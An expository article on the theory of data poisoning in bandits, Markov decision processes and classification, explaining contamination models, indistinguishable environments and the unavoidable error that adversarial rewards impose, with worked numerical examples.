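# Data poisoning that makes different reward environments look the same to a learner

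## What does the learner see, and what can the adversary change?

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of the data a machine-learning system learns from. In reinforcement learning, where a program improves its choices by acting and recording the rewards that follow, adversaries often alter the rewards, for example with fake clicks, planted reviews or dishonest human ratings. Programs can still learn well despite a good deal of this. But an adversary who controls enough of the data can sometimes make two situations that call for different actions produce exactly the same observations, and then no algorithm does well in both, however much data or computing power it has. Whether that can happen depends on what the learner sees and what the adversary can change.

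### Bandits and Markov decision processes

In a simple example, a website recommends one of two items, A or B, to each visitor. It receives a reward of 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. Visitors click on A 60% of the time and on B 50% of the time, but the site doesn't know either rate. The environment is whatever generates the learner's observations and rewards, which here is the visitors and their habits.

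This is a bandit problem, in which the learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and sees only the reward of the arm it chose. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the name to the slot machine, which takes the player's money, and gives online advertising as a standard application. If the site shows A to a visitor, it never finds out whether that visitor would have clicked on B. The learner therefore has to trade off collecting information against earning reward, which *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) treats as the defining difficulty of the bandit problem.

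In a bandit, showing A today leaves tomorrow's click rates as they were. A Markov decision process (MDP) drops that restriction. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the state that comes next. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, possibly at random. The value V(s) of a policy is the total reward it can expect from state s onward. Its Q-value Q(s, a) is the same total when the learner takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards:

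Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states and V counts only the steps that remain. When the process has no fixed end, a discount factor between 0 and 1 multiplies the second term, so that distant rewards count for less. An optimal policy picks, in every state, an action whose Q-value under optimal play is highest.

Suppose A is clickbait. An interested visitor who is shown A clicks with probability 0.6 and becomes bored whether or not they click. An interested visitor who is shown B clicks with probability 0.5 and stays interested. A bored visitor clicks on either item with probability 0.1. A visit lasts two steps and begins with an interested visitor. At the last step, the site should show A to an interested visitor because nothing follows, so that step is worth 0.6 with an interested visitor and 0.1 with a bored one. At the first step, the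 Q-values are therefore 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 for A and 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 for B, so the site should show B first, although A earns more immediately. Because Q-values include later rewards, a false reward in one state also distorts the learner's estimates for every action that leads there. Belomestny and colleagues point out that an MDP with a single state and a single step is a bandit.

### Regret

Regret is the reward a learner has lost by not following the best fixed arm or policy from the start. In a bandit, it is the best arm's average reward minus the chosen arm's average reward, summed over all T rounds. In the two-item case, each showing of B adds 0.1 to the regret. A site that tosses a fair coin for each of 1,000 visitors shows B about 500 times and has a regret of about 50. If the site always shows B, its regret is 100. Both figures grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so neither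 site is learning anything.

A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round goes to zero when the data are not poisoned. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) treats this as something any reasonable algorithm should achieve. Total regret may still rise. If it equals the square root of T after T rounds, it is about 32 after 1,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, but the average per round falls from 0.032 to 0.001.

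### True reward and observed reward

The environment generates a true reward, which the adversary can change before it reaches the learner as the observed reward. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) gives click fraud as an example. A bot keeps making searches that trigger a certain advertisement and never clicks on it, so that the advertisement looks unattractive and a competitor's takes its place.

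Regret then depends on which rewards one counts. Lykouris and colleagues count the corrupted ones. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, count the true averages, and argue that in click fraud or fake reviewing nobody cares how well the learner did on the fraudulent entries. If bots make B look better than A in every round, a site that always shows B has no regret by the observed clicks but loses 0.1 per round by the true averages. The true rewards are the right measure for deliberate poisoning. Counting the corrupted rewards makes more sense in another case that Lykouris and colleagues mention, building work next to a restaurant, because the diners really did have a worse evening.

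Poisoning also differs from tampering with a system's inputs after it has finished learning. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) mentions both among the threats from corrupted data. Twitter users misled a chatbot into making racist remarks by changing what it learned, whereas stickers can make a self-driving car misread a traffic sign without changing the car's policy. False rewards cannot hurt a policy that no longer learns, because it does not use rewards. But some systems keep learning after deployment. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) considers an attacker who falsifies rewards at test time. The agent under attack still adapts to its recent interactions, so those rewards are also learning data.

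### Three limits on the adversary

An adversary who could rewrite everything would leave the learner with nothing to go on, so every analysis sets a limit.

The oldest contamination model comes from the statistician Peter Huber. Under Huber contamination, each observation comes from the adversary with probability ε, the contamination rate, and from the true distribution otherwise. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, describe this as tossing a biased coin at every step. The adversary cannot choose which observations it corrupts, but it can set them to any value, however extreme, and can base that value on the history and the current state and action.

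The adversary can do more with a stored dataset. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, the data are N records, each holding a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The adversary reads them all, then replaces any εN of them with records it makes up. Zhang and colleagues also associate this model with Huber, but here the adversary chooses which records to corrupt, whereas in Maity and Mitra's version they are chosen at random.

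Under a corruption budget C, the adversary may alter rewards at any time, as long as the sizes of the changes add up to no more than C over the whole run. The budget does not limit the share of rewards it alters. Lykouris and colleagues introduced this limit for bandits.

A rate of ε = 0.1 and a budget of C = 100 limit what the adversary can change in a run of 1,000 rounds with clicks as rewards.

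| Limit | How many observations change | Who picks them | What a change can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber contamination, ε = 0.1 | About 100, usually between 80 and 120 | Chance | Put any value in place of the reward |
| Replacement in a stored dataset, ε = 0.1 | At most 100 | The adversary, after reading all 1,000 | Put any record in place of the old one, action and state included |
| Budget, C = 100 | At most 100 flipped clicks | The adversary, during the run | Move the reward, at a cost equal to the size of the move |

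The first row gives a range because, as *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) notes, only the average number of corrupted samples is fixed. The three adversaries corrupt similar numbers of samples in total, but they differ greatly in how much of one item's data they can corrupt when that data is scarce. If the site showed B in only 100 of the 1,000 rounds, Huber's coin corrupts about 10 of those. An adversary who replaces stored records can falsify all 100, and so can an adversary with a budget if it sees which item the site has shown.

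The budget differs from the rate in two further ways. It counts the size of each change, so if the rewards were star ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, the same C = 100 would let the adversary move all 1,000 ratings by 0.1. It also does not automatically grow with the number of rounds. In a run of a million rounds, a rate of 0.1 corrupts about 100,000 observations, while C = 100 still allows only 100 flipped clicks, or 0.01% of the total.

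### Who moves first

A weak adversary fixes its changes before the learner draws its action, while a strong one chooses them afterwards. In the protocol of Lykouris and colleagues, the weak adversary knows the probability that the learner will choose each arm and the reward each arm would give in the current round, but not which arm the learner will draw. The names vary between papers. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) calls this adversary "medium" and uses "weak" for one that ignores the learner's behaviour altogether.

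The weak adversary needs a much larger budget because it must commit to its changes before seeing the learner's choice. Suppose the adversary wants A's click rate of 0.6 to look like 0.4. It can do this by hiding one click in three, which uses an average of 0.2 units of budget per round in which it acts. If the site shows A in 50 of 1,000 rounds, the strong adversary acts only in those 50 and uses about 10 units. The weak one has to prepare its change in all 1,000, because A might come up in any of them, and uses about 200. Wang and colleagues describe the same contrast in general terms. Against some algorithms, an attacker who sees the choice can do lasting damage with a budget that grows only logarithmically with T, while one who commits first needs a budget proportional to T.

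*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) shows that the two adversaries can also be treated as one whose corruption is measured in two ways. The adversary plans a change for every action in advance. The strong measure counts only the change on the action the learner took, and the weak measure counts the largest change planned for any action.

The learner's own randomness therefore protects it from a weak adversary. If the site follows a fixed rule, a weak adversary can work out the next choice and attack only when A is due, so it can do as much as a strong one.

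Random choice also creates a weakness against the strong adversary. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) identifies this weakness as the main difficulty. Many bandit algorithms divide each observed reward by the probability with which they chose the arm, so that their estimates don't underweight rarely chosen arms. If the site shows A with probability 0.05, one click on A counts as 20. A weak adversary who plans to hide a click on A gains that factor of 20 only one time in 20, so each unit of budget moves the estimate by 1 on average. A strong adversary can wait until the site shows A, so every unit moves the estimate by 20.

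### How different two sources of data are

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when some event is certain under one and impossible under the other. For a finite set of outcomes, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities.

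Suppose one coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.5. The event on which they differ most in one toss is heads (or tails), so the distance is 0.1. Someone who sees one toss of a coin picked at random can identify the coin with probability at most (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55, barely better than guessing. After 1,000 tosses, the distance between the two possible records is above 0.99, because the first coin gives about 600 heads and the second about 500, and chance seldom moves either count by more than 35. An honest learner can eventually tell A from B in the same way, since any difference between them adds up over the rounds. If the two coins have the same bias, the distance stays 0 however many times they are tossed.

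### Hiding and steering

An adversary can use these powers to hide which environment is real or to steer the learner. To hide the real environment, it alters the data so that two environments with different best actions give observations at distance zero from each other. The site would then see the same pattern of clicks whether A or B was better. To steer the learner, it presents one false environment in which its target arm or policy looks best. Di and Gu cite earlier work in which a small budget was enough to steer standard bandit algorithms to a target arm.

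The hider does not favour either A or B, and it succeeds however the learner works, because no method can recover a difference that the data do not contain. The steerer wants the site to show a particular item and relies on the learner's competence, because the more closely the site follows the clicks it observes, the more reliably it ends up showing that item.

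## How can two different environments be made to produce the same data?

Under Huber contamination, chance decides which rewards the adversary controls, and the adversary decides what those rewards look like. If the true rewards follow a distribution P and the adversary draws its false ones from a distribution Q, the learner sees the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ.

Two environments with reward distributions P₁ and P₂ therefore produce the same data if there are false distributions Q₁ and Q₂ such that

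(1 − ε)P₁ + εQ₁ = (1 − ε)P₂ + εQ₂.

Such a Q₁ and Q₂ exist whenever P₁ and P₂ are close enough together, and ε alone determines how close that is.

### Click rates of 0.5 and 0.6

Suppose the adversary controls one click report in eleven, so ε = 1/11. If an item's true click rate is 0.5 and the adversary always reports a click, the observed click rate is (10/11 × 0.5) + 1/11 = 6/11. If the true rate is 0.6 and the adversary never reports a click, the observed rate is 10/11 × 0.6, which is also 6/11, or about 54.5%.

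The adversary hides which of two items is better by falsifying reports about both. In World A, the environment of the earlier example, visitors click on A 60% of the time and on B 50% of the time. In World B, these rates are swapped.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| True click rate of item A | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| False reports about item A | Never a click | Always a click |
| True click rate of item B | 0.5 | 0.6 |
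| False reports about item B | Always a click | Never a click |
| Observed click rate of either item | 6/11 | 6/11 |

The two worlds, each with its own adversary, are an indistinguishable pair because their observed data have the same distribution, even though the site should show A in one world and B in the other. Falsifying reports about both items requires less contamination than falsifying reports about only one. If the adversary left A alone at 0.6, it would have to make B look the same at 0.5 and at 0.7 to reverse the order by the same margin, which takes a contamination rate of 1/6.

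Each adversary follows a fixed rule for each item and ignores everything the site has done so far. At a rate of exactly 1/11, the adversary needs to know only which item is really better. *Bandits Corrupted by Nature* (Basu, Maillard and Mathieu, 2022) constructs the same kind of pair for accidental corruption. Its example is a beekeeper who compares treatments against varroa mites by counting the dead mites, and sometimes miscounts.

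At a lower contamination rate, the attack fails. If an item's true click rate is p, an adversary with contamination rate ε can lower the observed rate to (1 − ε)p by never reporting a click, or raise it to (1 − ε)p + ε by always reporting one. With ε = 0.05, an item with a true rate of 0.5 has an observed rate between 0.475 and 0.525, and an item with a true rate of 0.6 has one between 0.57 and 0.62. A site that knows ε and counts for long enough can tell the two items apart. As ε rises, the ranges widen, and they first touch at ε = 1/11.

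### The matching condition

For any two reward distributions, a match exists exactly when their total variation distance is at most ε/(1 − ε).

To see that a larger distance rules out a match, suppose that the two mixtures are equal and rearrange the equation:

(1 − ε)(P₁ − P₂) = ε(Q₂ − Q₁).

For any event, the probabilities under Q₁ and Q₂ differ by at most 1, so the right-hand side is at most ε. The probabilities under P₁ and P₂ therefore differ by at most ε/(1 − ε). This holds for every event, so the total variation distance between P₁ and P₂, which is the largest such difference, is also at most ε/(1 − ε).

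For the other direction, Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, give the false distributions explicitly. Write t for the total variation distance between P₁ and P₂. Then, for each possible reward x,

Q₁(x) = max(P₂(x) − P₁(x), 0) / t,

Q₂(x) = max(P₁(x) − P₂(x), 0) / t.

In other words, Q₁ supplies the rewards that are too rare under P₁, in proportion to the shortfall, and Q₂ does the same for P₂. The probabilities in P₁ and P₂ both add up to 1, so whatever P₁ lacks on some rewards it has in excess on others. The shortfalls and the excesses each add up to t, and dividing by t turns them into proper distributions. If t equals ε/(1 − ε), then ε/t equals 1 − ε, and the first mixture becomes

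(1 − ε)P₁(x) + (1 − ε) max(P₂(x) − P₁(x), 0) = (1 − ε) max(P₁(x), P₂(x)).

The result stays the same if P₁ and P₂ change places, so the second mixture is identical to the first.

For clicks, the formulas give the two adversaries above, one that always reports a click and one that never does. In a less obvious example with ratings of one to three stars, t is 0.2, so the adversary needs ε = 1/6.

| Stars | P₁ | P₂ | Larger of the two | Q₁ | Q₂ | Observed in both cases |
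|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 5/12 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1/2 | 0 | 4/12 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1/2 | 0 | 3/12 |

The true average is 1.7 stars under P₁ and 2.0 under P₂, but the learner sees an average of about 1.83 either way.

An adversary that controls more of the rewards than it needs can leave some of them unchanged. Making two environments at distance t look the same requires false rewards in a share ε′ = t/(1 + t) of the data. If the adversary controls a larger share ε, it lies on a randomly chosen fraction ε′/ε of its turns and passes on the true reward on the others. True rewards then make up 1 − ε′ of the data and false ones ε′, as before. With click rates of 0.5 and 0.6, t is 0.1, so an adversary with ε = 0.2 lies on 5/11 of its turns.

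The adversary needs to control about 1% of the rewards to hide a distance of 0.01 between two reward distributions, a third to hide a distance of 0.5, and half to hide a distance of 1, the maximum. An adversary who controls at least half the rewards can therefore make any two distributions look the same.

The condition depends on the distance between the distributions, not the difference between their averages. When all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the averages cannot differ by more than the distance, so an adversary with a rate of 1/11 can hide a difference of at most 0.1. Without such a range, an adversary with a small rate can hide a very large difference. Suppose one item never earns anything, and another earns 1,000 on one showing in a hundred and nothing on the rest. Their averages are 0 and 10, but the distance between their distributions is 0.01, so an adversary with a rate of 1/101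 can make them look the same.

Basu and colleagues express the condition in terms of the standard deviation σ of the rewards, so that it applies on any scale. For two arms that give a reward with probabilities that add up to 1, such as 0.45 and 0.55, the adversary can make the arms look the same if their average rewards differ by at most 2σε/√(1 − 2ε). If the rewards are clicks at those rates, σ is about 0.497, and with ε = 1/11 the formula gives 0.1, which agrees with the general condition. If each click counted as ten times as much reward, both σ and the difference the adversary could hide would be ten times as large.

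### Why every learner fails in one of the two environments

When the first visitor arrives, the site has no data, so it shows A with the same probability in World A as in World B. The report it receives has the same distribution in both worlds. The site's second choice depends only on that report and its own rule, so it also has the same distribution in both worlds. The same holds for every later visitor. Over T rounds, the site therefore shows A the same average number of times, n, in both worlds.

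Measured by the true click rates, the site's expected regret is 0.1 × (T − n) in World A, where each showing of B is a mistake, and 0.1 × n in World B. These add up to 0.1 × T for any n, so at least one of them is 0.05 × T or more. With 1,000 visitors, every method therefore has an expected regret of at least 50 in one of the two worlds. Tossing a coin for each visitor gives an expected regret of 50 in both, so no method can guarantee a lower expected regret than coin tossing.

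More data doesn't help, because the observations have the same distribution in both worlds no matter how many there are, while the regret keeps growing in proportion to T. More computing power doesn't help either, because the results of any calculation on those observations also have the same distribution in both worlds. A site that initially thought World A was 70% likely should still think so at the end, since every report was equally probable in both worlds.

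Randomising only changes how the regret is divided between the two worlds. A site that always shows A has no regret in World A but a regret of 100 in World B. When a weak adversary has a corruption budget, an unpredictable learner forces it to use more of that budget. Here, however, the adversary has already fixed its rule for every item, so it gains nothing from predicting the site's choices.

The argument also covers MDPs, and with them algorithms such as Q-learning, because a bandit is an MDP with a single state.

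Outside the matching condition, data regain their value. In *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015), Chen, Gao and Ren analyse a simple test. It takes the event on which P₁ and P₂ differ most and asks whether its observed frequency is closer to the probability under P₁ or under P₂. For an item with a click rate of either 0.5 or 0.6, the test just asks which of the two is nearer to the observed rate. If the distance t is greater than 2ε, the two worst-case error probabilities after n observations add up to at most

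4 exp(−n(t − 2ε)²/2).

With t = 0.1 and ε = 0.04, that is below 0.02% after 50,000 visitors. With ε = 1/11, no number of visitors is enough. The test requires a distance greater than 2ε, which is stricter than the matching condition, but it doesn't require knowing ε. Between ε = 0.05 and ε = 1/11, knowing ε still makes it possible to separate the two click rates by comparing the ranges described above.

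### One real attacker is enough

Only one of the two worlds exists, with one adversary. Suppose World A is real, and a competitor suppresses clicks on item A and fakes clicks on item B, so that the site observes a rate of 6/11 for both. The site can't rule out World B, because World B with its own adversary would have produced the same observations. This second adversary doesn't have to exist, as long as it is possible given what the site knows.

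The real attacker cannot be sure that the site will make the wrong choice. If the site favours A, it loses nothing in World A. But it would also have favoured A in World B, so its success is luck, and no method can guarantee success in both worlds.

The site can still narrow down the true rate if it knows an upper limit for ε. If it knows that the adversary controls at most 1/11 of the reports, an observed rate of 6/11 means that the true rate lies between 0.5 and 0.6. But the site has to get that limit from outside the data because, as Chen and colleagues point out, nobody can estimate ε when the false distribution is unknown. For instance, an adversary could draw its false reports from the true distribution, and the data would then look the same at every contamination rate.

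### Kearns and Li's four points

The construction comes from research on classification. Michael Kearns and Ming Li introduced it as the "method of induced distributions" in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, which appeared at a conference in 1988 and in a journal in 1993.

Kearns and Li used Leslie Valiant's model of learning, now known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The learner studies random examples of an unknown category and then has to classify new items. It can request either a member or a non-member. With probability ε, an adversary answers the request and may return any item. The finished classifier must be wrong about less than a fraction α of the members and less than a fraction α of the non-members. Kearns and Li write ε for this error limit, but here ε remains the contamination rate.

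Their proof needs only four points, which could be four kinds of email that a spam filter has to classify. Lottery scams are always spam, and personal letters are always legitimate. In one environment newsletters are spam and invoices are legitimate, and in the other it is the reverse. With α = 0.1, requests for an example of spam produce these answers:

| | Scams | Newsletters | Invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
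| Newsletters are spam: honest answers | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Newsletters are spam: adversary's answers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Invoices are spam: honest answers | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Invoices are spam: adversary's answers | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Observed in both environments, ε = 1/11 | 9/11 | 1/11 | 1/11 |

Requests for legitimate mail work the same way, with letters in place of scams and the roles of newsletters and invoices exchanged.

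In general, the kind of mail that really is spam appears with probability (1 − ε)α, and the adversary's substitute appears with probability ε. The two probabilities are equal when ε = α/(1 + α). This agrees with the matching condition, α = ε/(1 − ε), because the honest distributions are at distance α from each other.

A filter that gives every newsletter the same label, and every invoice the same label, cannot be good enough in both environments. A single wrong label makes it misjudge 10% of the spam or 10% of the legitimate mail, and a good enough filter must misjudge less than 10%. If the learner produces a good filter 99% of the time in one environment, it fails at least 99% of the time in the other.

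Kearns and Li prove this for every class of categories that contains two such categories and four such points. Their limit holds for any algorithm, number of examples and running time. They also use the step in which an adversary with a higher error rate tosses a biased coin to decide when to act honestly. They say that, as a rule of thumb, 90% accuracy requires an error rate below about 10%.

Random mistakes are far less harmful because they shrink the difference between two environments without removing it. Kearns and Li contrast their limit with results by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird, whose algorithms can learn some classes of categories even when chance mislabels almost half the examples. If chance reversed 40% of all click reports, an item with a true click rate of 0.5 would still show 0.5, and one with a true rate of 0.6 would show 0.52. A site could still tell them apart by counting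 more reports. A malicious adversary can remove the same difference by controlling 9% of the reports, because it can push the observed rate up in one environment and down in the other.

An adversary needs to corrupt even less of the data when it can make more than two environments look the same. Kearns and Li show this for learners that see only examples of the category they are learning. Suppose a filter learns only from spam, and ten of eleven suspicious senders are spammers, each responsible for 1% of all spam. The eleventh sends all the legitimate mail. With a corruption rate of 1/101, the adversary can add enough false spam reports about the honest sender that all eleven appear equally often. The filter has to block at least one of them, because otherwise it misses 10% of the spam, but any sender it blocks might be the honest one. For t suspects, the corruption rate needed is slightly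 below α/(t − 1).

The failure is milder than with two environments, though. Kearns and Li note that a learner can pick one suspect at random and be wrong with probability only 1/t.

Learning is possible just below the two-environment threshold of α/(1 + α), but it takes many examples, and at the threshold no number is enough. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that a learner needs at least on the order of α/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where Δ is how far the contamination rate lies below the threshold and d measures how rich the class of categories is. With α = 0.1, the first term is 1,000 when Δ is 0.01 and 100,000 when Δ is 0.001.

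### What changes if the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt

In Kearns and Li's model, as under Huber contamination, the adversary can corrupt only randomly selected examples. An adversary who replaces records in a stored dataset is stronger because it chooses which records to replace. The 2024 survey *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* describes the difference in terms of what each adversary can do to the data: a Huber adversary can only add points, whereas the stronger one can also remove them.

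In the click example, the power to remove points nearly halves the share of records an adversary must corrupt. By changing 5% of the records, the adversary can turn non-clicks into clicks to raise a true click rate of 0.5 to 0.55, or do the reverse to lower a true rate of 0.6 to 0.55. A Huber adversary needs to corrupt about 9%, because some of the records it replaces already had the value it wants. In general, the stronger adversary can reach any distribution within a distance of ε from the true one. It can therefore make two distributions produce the same data if they are up to 2ε apart, whereas the limit for a Huber adversary is ε/(1 − ε).

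Classification has the same two limits. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two adversaries. Under "malicious noise", chance picks which examples the adversary can corrupt, and under "nasty noise", the adversary picks them. A learner whose classifier always gives the same item the same label can guarantee an error of at best ε/(1 − ε) under malicious noise and 2ε under nasty noise. A classifier that randomises its labels can do better. In the email example, a filter that labels newsletters and invoices at random misjudges 5% of the spam in either environment, while a fixed filter risks misjudging 10%. As with the clicks, randomisation spreads the loss over the two environments, but the learner still can't tell which one is real.

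The adversary's choice therefore hurts a learner with unlimited computing power by at most a factor of about two. Blanc and colleagues ask how much it hurts a learner that has to finish in a reasonable time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a power of the problem's size.

Letting the adversary choose which examples to corrupt adds little to its power if the learner has to handle every possible distribution of examples. Blanc and colleagues show how to convert any efficient algorithm that tolerates malicious noise into one that tolerates nasty noise at the same rate ε. If the original algorithm has error α, the new one has error of about α(1 − ε) + ε. An algorithm that reaches the limit for malicious noise, ε/(1 − ε), therefore converts to one with error of about 2ε, the limit for nasty noise.

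If the learner only has to handle one known distribution, the gap between malicious and nasty noise can be arbitrarily large. For any factor r, Blanc and colleagues construct a class of categories that an efficient algorithm can learn accurately under malicious noise at some rate ε, but that no efficient algorithm can learn to even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate ε/r. The proof assumes, as much of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The gap is much smaller for algorithms that ignore contradictory examples, such as the same email labelled both spam and legitimate. If an efficient algorithm of this kind tolerates malicious noise at rate ε, it can be converted into an efficient algorithm that tolerates nasty noise at just under ε/2.

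A learner fails on an indistinguishable pair because the data lack the information it needs, whereas in the failure at ε/r the data still contain that information and a learner with enough time could extract it.

### Poisoning aimed at a single prediction

The adversaries described so far try to make the learner do badly overall. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) study an adversary that wants the learner to misclassify one particular item. Their example is a business that plants fake likes and comments on a social network to change what particular users see. The adversary sees the training examples, the item and its correct label, then changes up to a share ε of the training examples.

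Chornomaz and colleagues reduce the problem to predicting a coin toss. The learner sees n past tosses and predicts the next one, and the adversary knows how the next toss will land before it alters the record. Suppose the coin is fair, the record has 10,000 tosses, and the learner always predicts whichever side has come up more often. The number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000, so an adversary who may change 1% of the tosses can almost always make the wrong side the majority. This makes the learner wrong about 98% of the time, whereas random guessing would be wrong half the time. Chornomaz and colleagues credit earlier work by Hanneke, Karbasi and others with the general result that, when no classifier fits the data perfectly, an adversary can push the error of any deterministic learner close to 100%.

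Randomisation does help here. A learner can predict heads with a probability that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the share of heads goes from 1/2 − w to 1/2 + w. An adversary who moves the share of heads by ε then changes the prediction with a probability of only about ε/(2w). But a large w makes the learner bet too often on the less likely side of a clearly biased coin, which causes a loss of order w. This loss balances the loss from the adversary's change when w is about √ε.

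Chornomaz and colleagues prove that no learner does substantially better. A learner that predicts well on honest data must switch from mostly predicting tails to mostly predicting heads as the coin's bias goes from about 1/2 − √ε to 1/2 + √ε. Somewhere in that range, its probability of predicting heads must rise by order √ε within an interval of length 2ε. The adversary picks a coin whose bias is in the middle of that interval. It then makes the learner less likely to predict the next toss correctly by making the record look like that of a coin with a bias lower by ε if the toss will be heads, or higher by ε if it will be tails.

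The learner's extra error, compared with always betting on the likelier side, is therefore of order √ε. At ε = 1%, √ε is 10%. An adversary who doesn't know the next toss can at most make a coin with a bias of 0.49 look like one with a bias of 0.51, and mistaking one for the other raises the learner's error by only two percentage points.

The damage also grows with the number of separate things the learner has to learn. If there are d coins, each accounts for about n/d of the tosses, and the adversary can use its whole allowance on the coin the learner will be asked about. The contamination rate for that coin is dε, so the extra error is of order √(dε). If some classifier in the class fits the honest data perfectly, the unavoidable error is smaller, of order dε, and a learner can achieve this without randomising.

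The random numbers don't need to be secret. Chornomaz and colleagues show that a learner can have the same guarantee even when the adversary sees them before altering the data, because the distribution of the examples was fixed before anyone drew them. More data doesn't remove the limit, because for every learner there is a single distribution of examples on which the adversary can force an extra error of order √(dε) at arbitrarily large sample sizes.

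## What error remains however much data the learner gathers?

Gathering more data never removes the ambiguity under a constant contamination rate, because the share of false rewards in the data stays the same. Under a corruption budget, that share falls as the run goes on.

### The largest difference the adversary can hide

In the click example with ε = 1/11, the site can tell only that an item's true click rate lies between 0.5 and 0.6. Its safest estimate is 0.55, which is wrong by at most 0.05. Any other estimate is more than 0.05 away from 0.5 or from 0.6. The smallest error bound the site can guarantee is therefore half the difference between the two rates.

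The same reasoning applies to any quantity θ that a learner wants to estimate, such as an average reward or a Q-value. Statisticians call the largest difference in θ that an adversary can hide the modulus of continuity. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) defines it as

ω(ε) = sup{|θ₁ − θ₂| : TV(P₁, P₂) ≤ ε/(1 − ε)},

where TV is the total variation distance and sup stands for the largest possible value. The inequality on the right is the matching condition. No method can guarantee an error below ω(ε)/2. A learner that knows ε and has unlimited data can reach that limit by taking the midpoint of all the values of θ that fit the data.

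Limited data also causes sampling error. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024), which traces the idea to the statisticians Donoho and Liu, gives the best guaranteed error, up to constant factors, as the larger of ω(ε) and the error that would remain with unpoisoned data. With ε = 0.04, an adversary can hide a difference of about 0.042 between two click rates, so an error of 0.021 is unavoidable. The sampling error of a click rate near one half is about 0.5/√n after n showings, which falls to 0.021 after 576 showings. A hundred times as many showings would reduce the sampling error to 0.002, but the error of 0.021 from poisoning would remain.

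Conversely, contamination does little harm while ε is below about 1/√n. In 10,000 showings, 100 false reports distort the click rate about as much as chance does. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* finds the same pattern for estimates of how several variables vary together. The number of outliers a method can tolerate without losing accuracy grows with the square root of the sample size.

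The unavoidable error depends heavily on what the learner knows about the true rewards. For the average reward, the smallest error that any method can guarantee is:

| What the learner knows about the true rewards | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Each is 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 0.021 |
| They follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 | 0.013 | 0.052 |
| Their standard deviation is at most 1 | 0.101 | 0.209 |
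| Nothing | No limit | No limit |

In the first two rows, the error is roughly proportional to ε. In the third it equals √(ε/(1 − 2ε)), so cutting a small contamination rate to a quarter only roughly halves the error. If the learner doesn't know the shape of the distribution, a few rare, large rewards could account for much of the average, and the adversary can hide or invent such rewards with little contamination.

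The unavoidable error also depends on what the learner is estimating. One task in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* is to find the direction in which data vary most. The unavoidable error for this task is of order ε/λ, where λ measures how much more the data vary in that direction than in others. If λ is small, distributions with very different main directions are almost the same, so a little contamination can hide a large difference in direction.

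### A lower bound for Q-learning

Maity and Mitra use a pair of indistinguishable environments to find the unavoidable error for Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the Q-value of each action from experience. Both are MDPs with one state and one action, where the learner collects a reward at every step and the discount factor is γ. If the average reward is R, the Q-value is R + γR + γ²R + …, which equals R/(1 − γ).

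In the good environment, the true reward is σ/√ε with probability ε/(4(1 − ε)) and otherwise 0. In the bad environment, it is −σ/√ε with the same probability and otherwise 0. The average rewards are therefore

±σ√ε / (4(1 − ε)),

and the variance is below σ²/2 in both. When the adversary controls the reward in the good environment, it reports −σ/√ε half the time, 0 a quarter of the time and +σ/√ε a quarter of the time. In the bad environment it does the same with the signs reversed.

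The learner then sees +σ/√ε in the good environment with probability

(1 − ε) × ε/(4(1 − ε)) + ε × 1/4 = ε/2.

The learner sees −σ/√ε, which comes only from the adversary, with probability ε × 1/2 = ε/2, the same probability as +σ/√ε. The remaining 1 − ε of the observations are 0. Reversing the signs leaves this distribution unchanged, so the bad environment produces the same one.

With σ = 1, ε = 0.04 and γ = 0.9, the numbers are:

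| | Good environment | Bad environment |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | +5 (1.04%), 0 (98.96%) | −5 (1.04%), 0 (98.96%) |
| Adversary's rewards | −5 (50%), 0 (25%), +5 (25%) | −5 (25%), 0 (25%), +5 (50%) |
| Observed rewards | −5 (2%), 0 (96%), +5 (2%) | −5 (2%), 0 (96%), +5 (2%) |
| True average reward | +0.052 | −0.052 |
| True Q-value | +0.52 | −0.52 |

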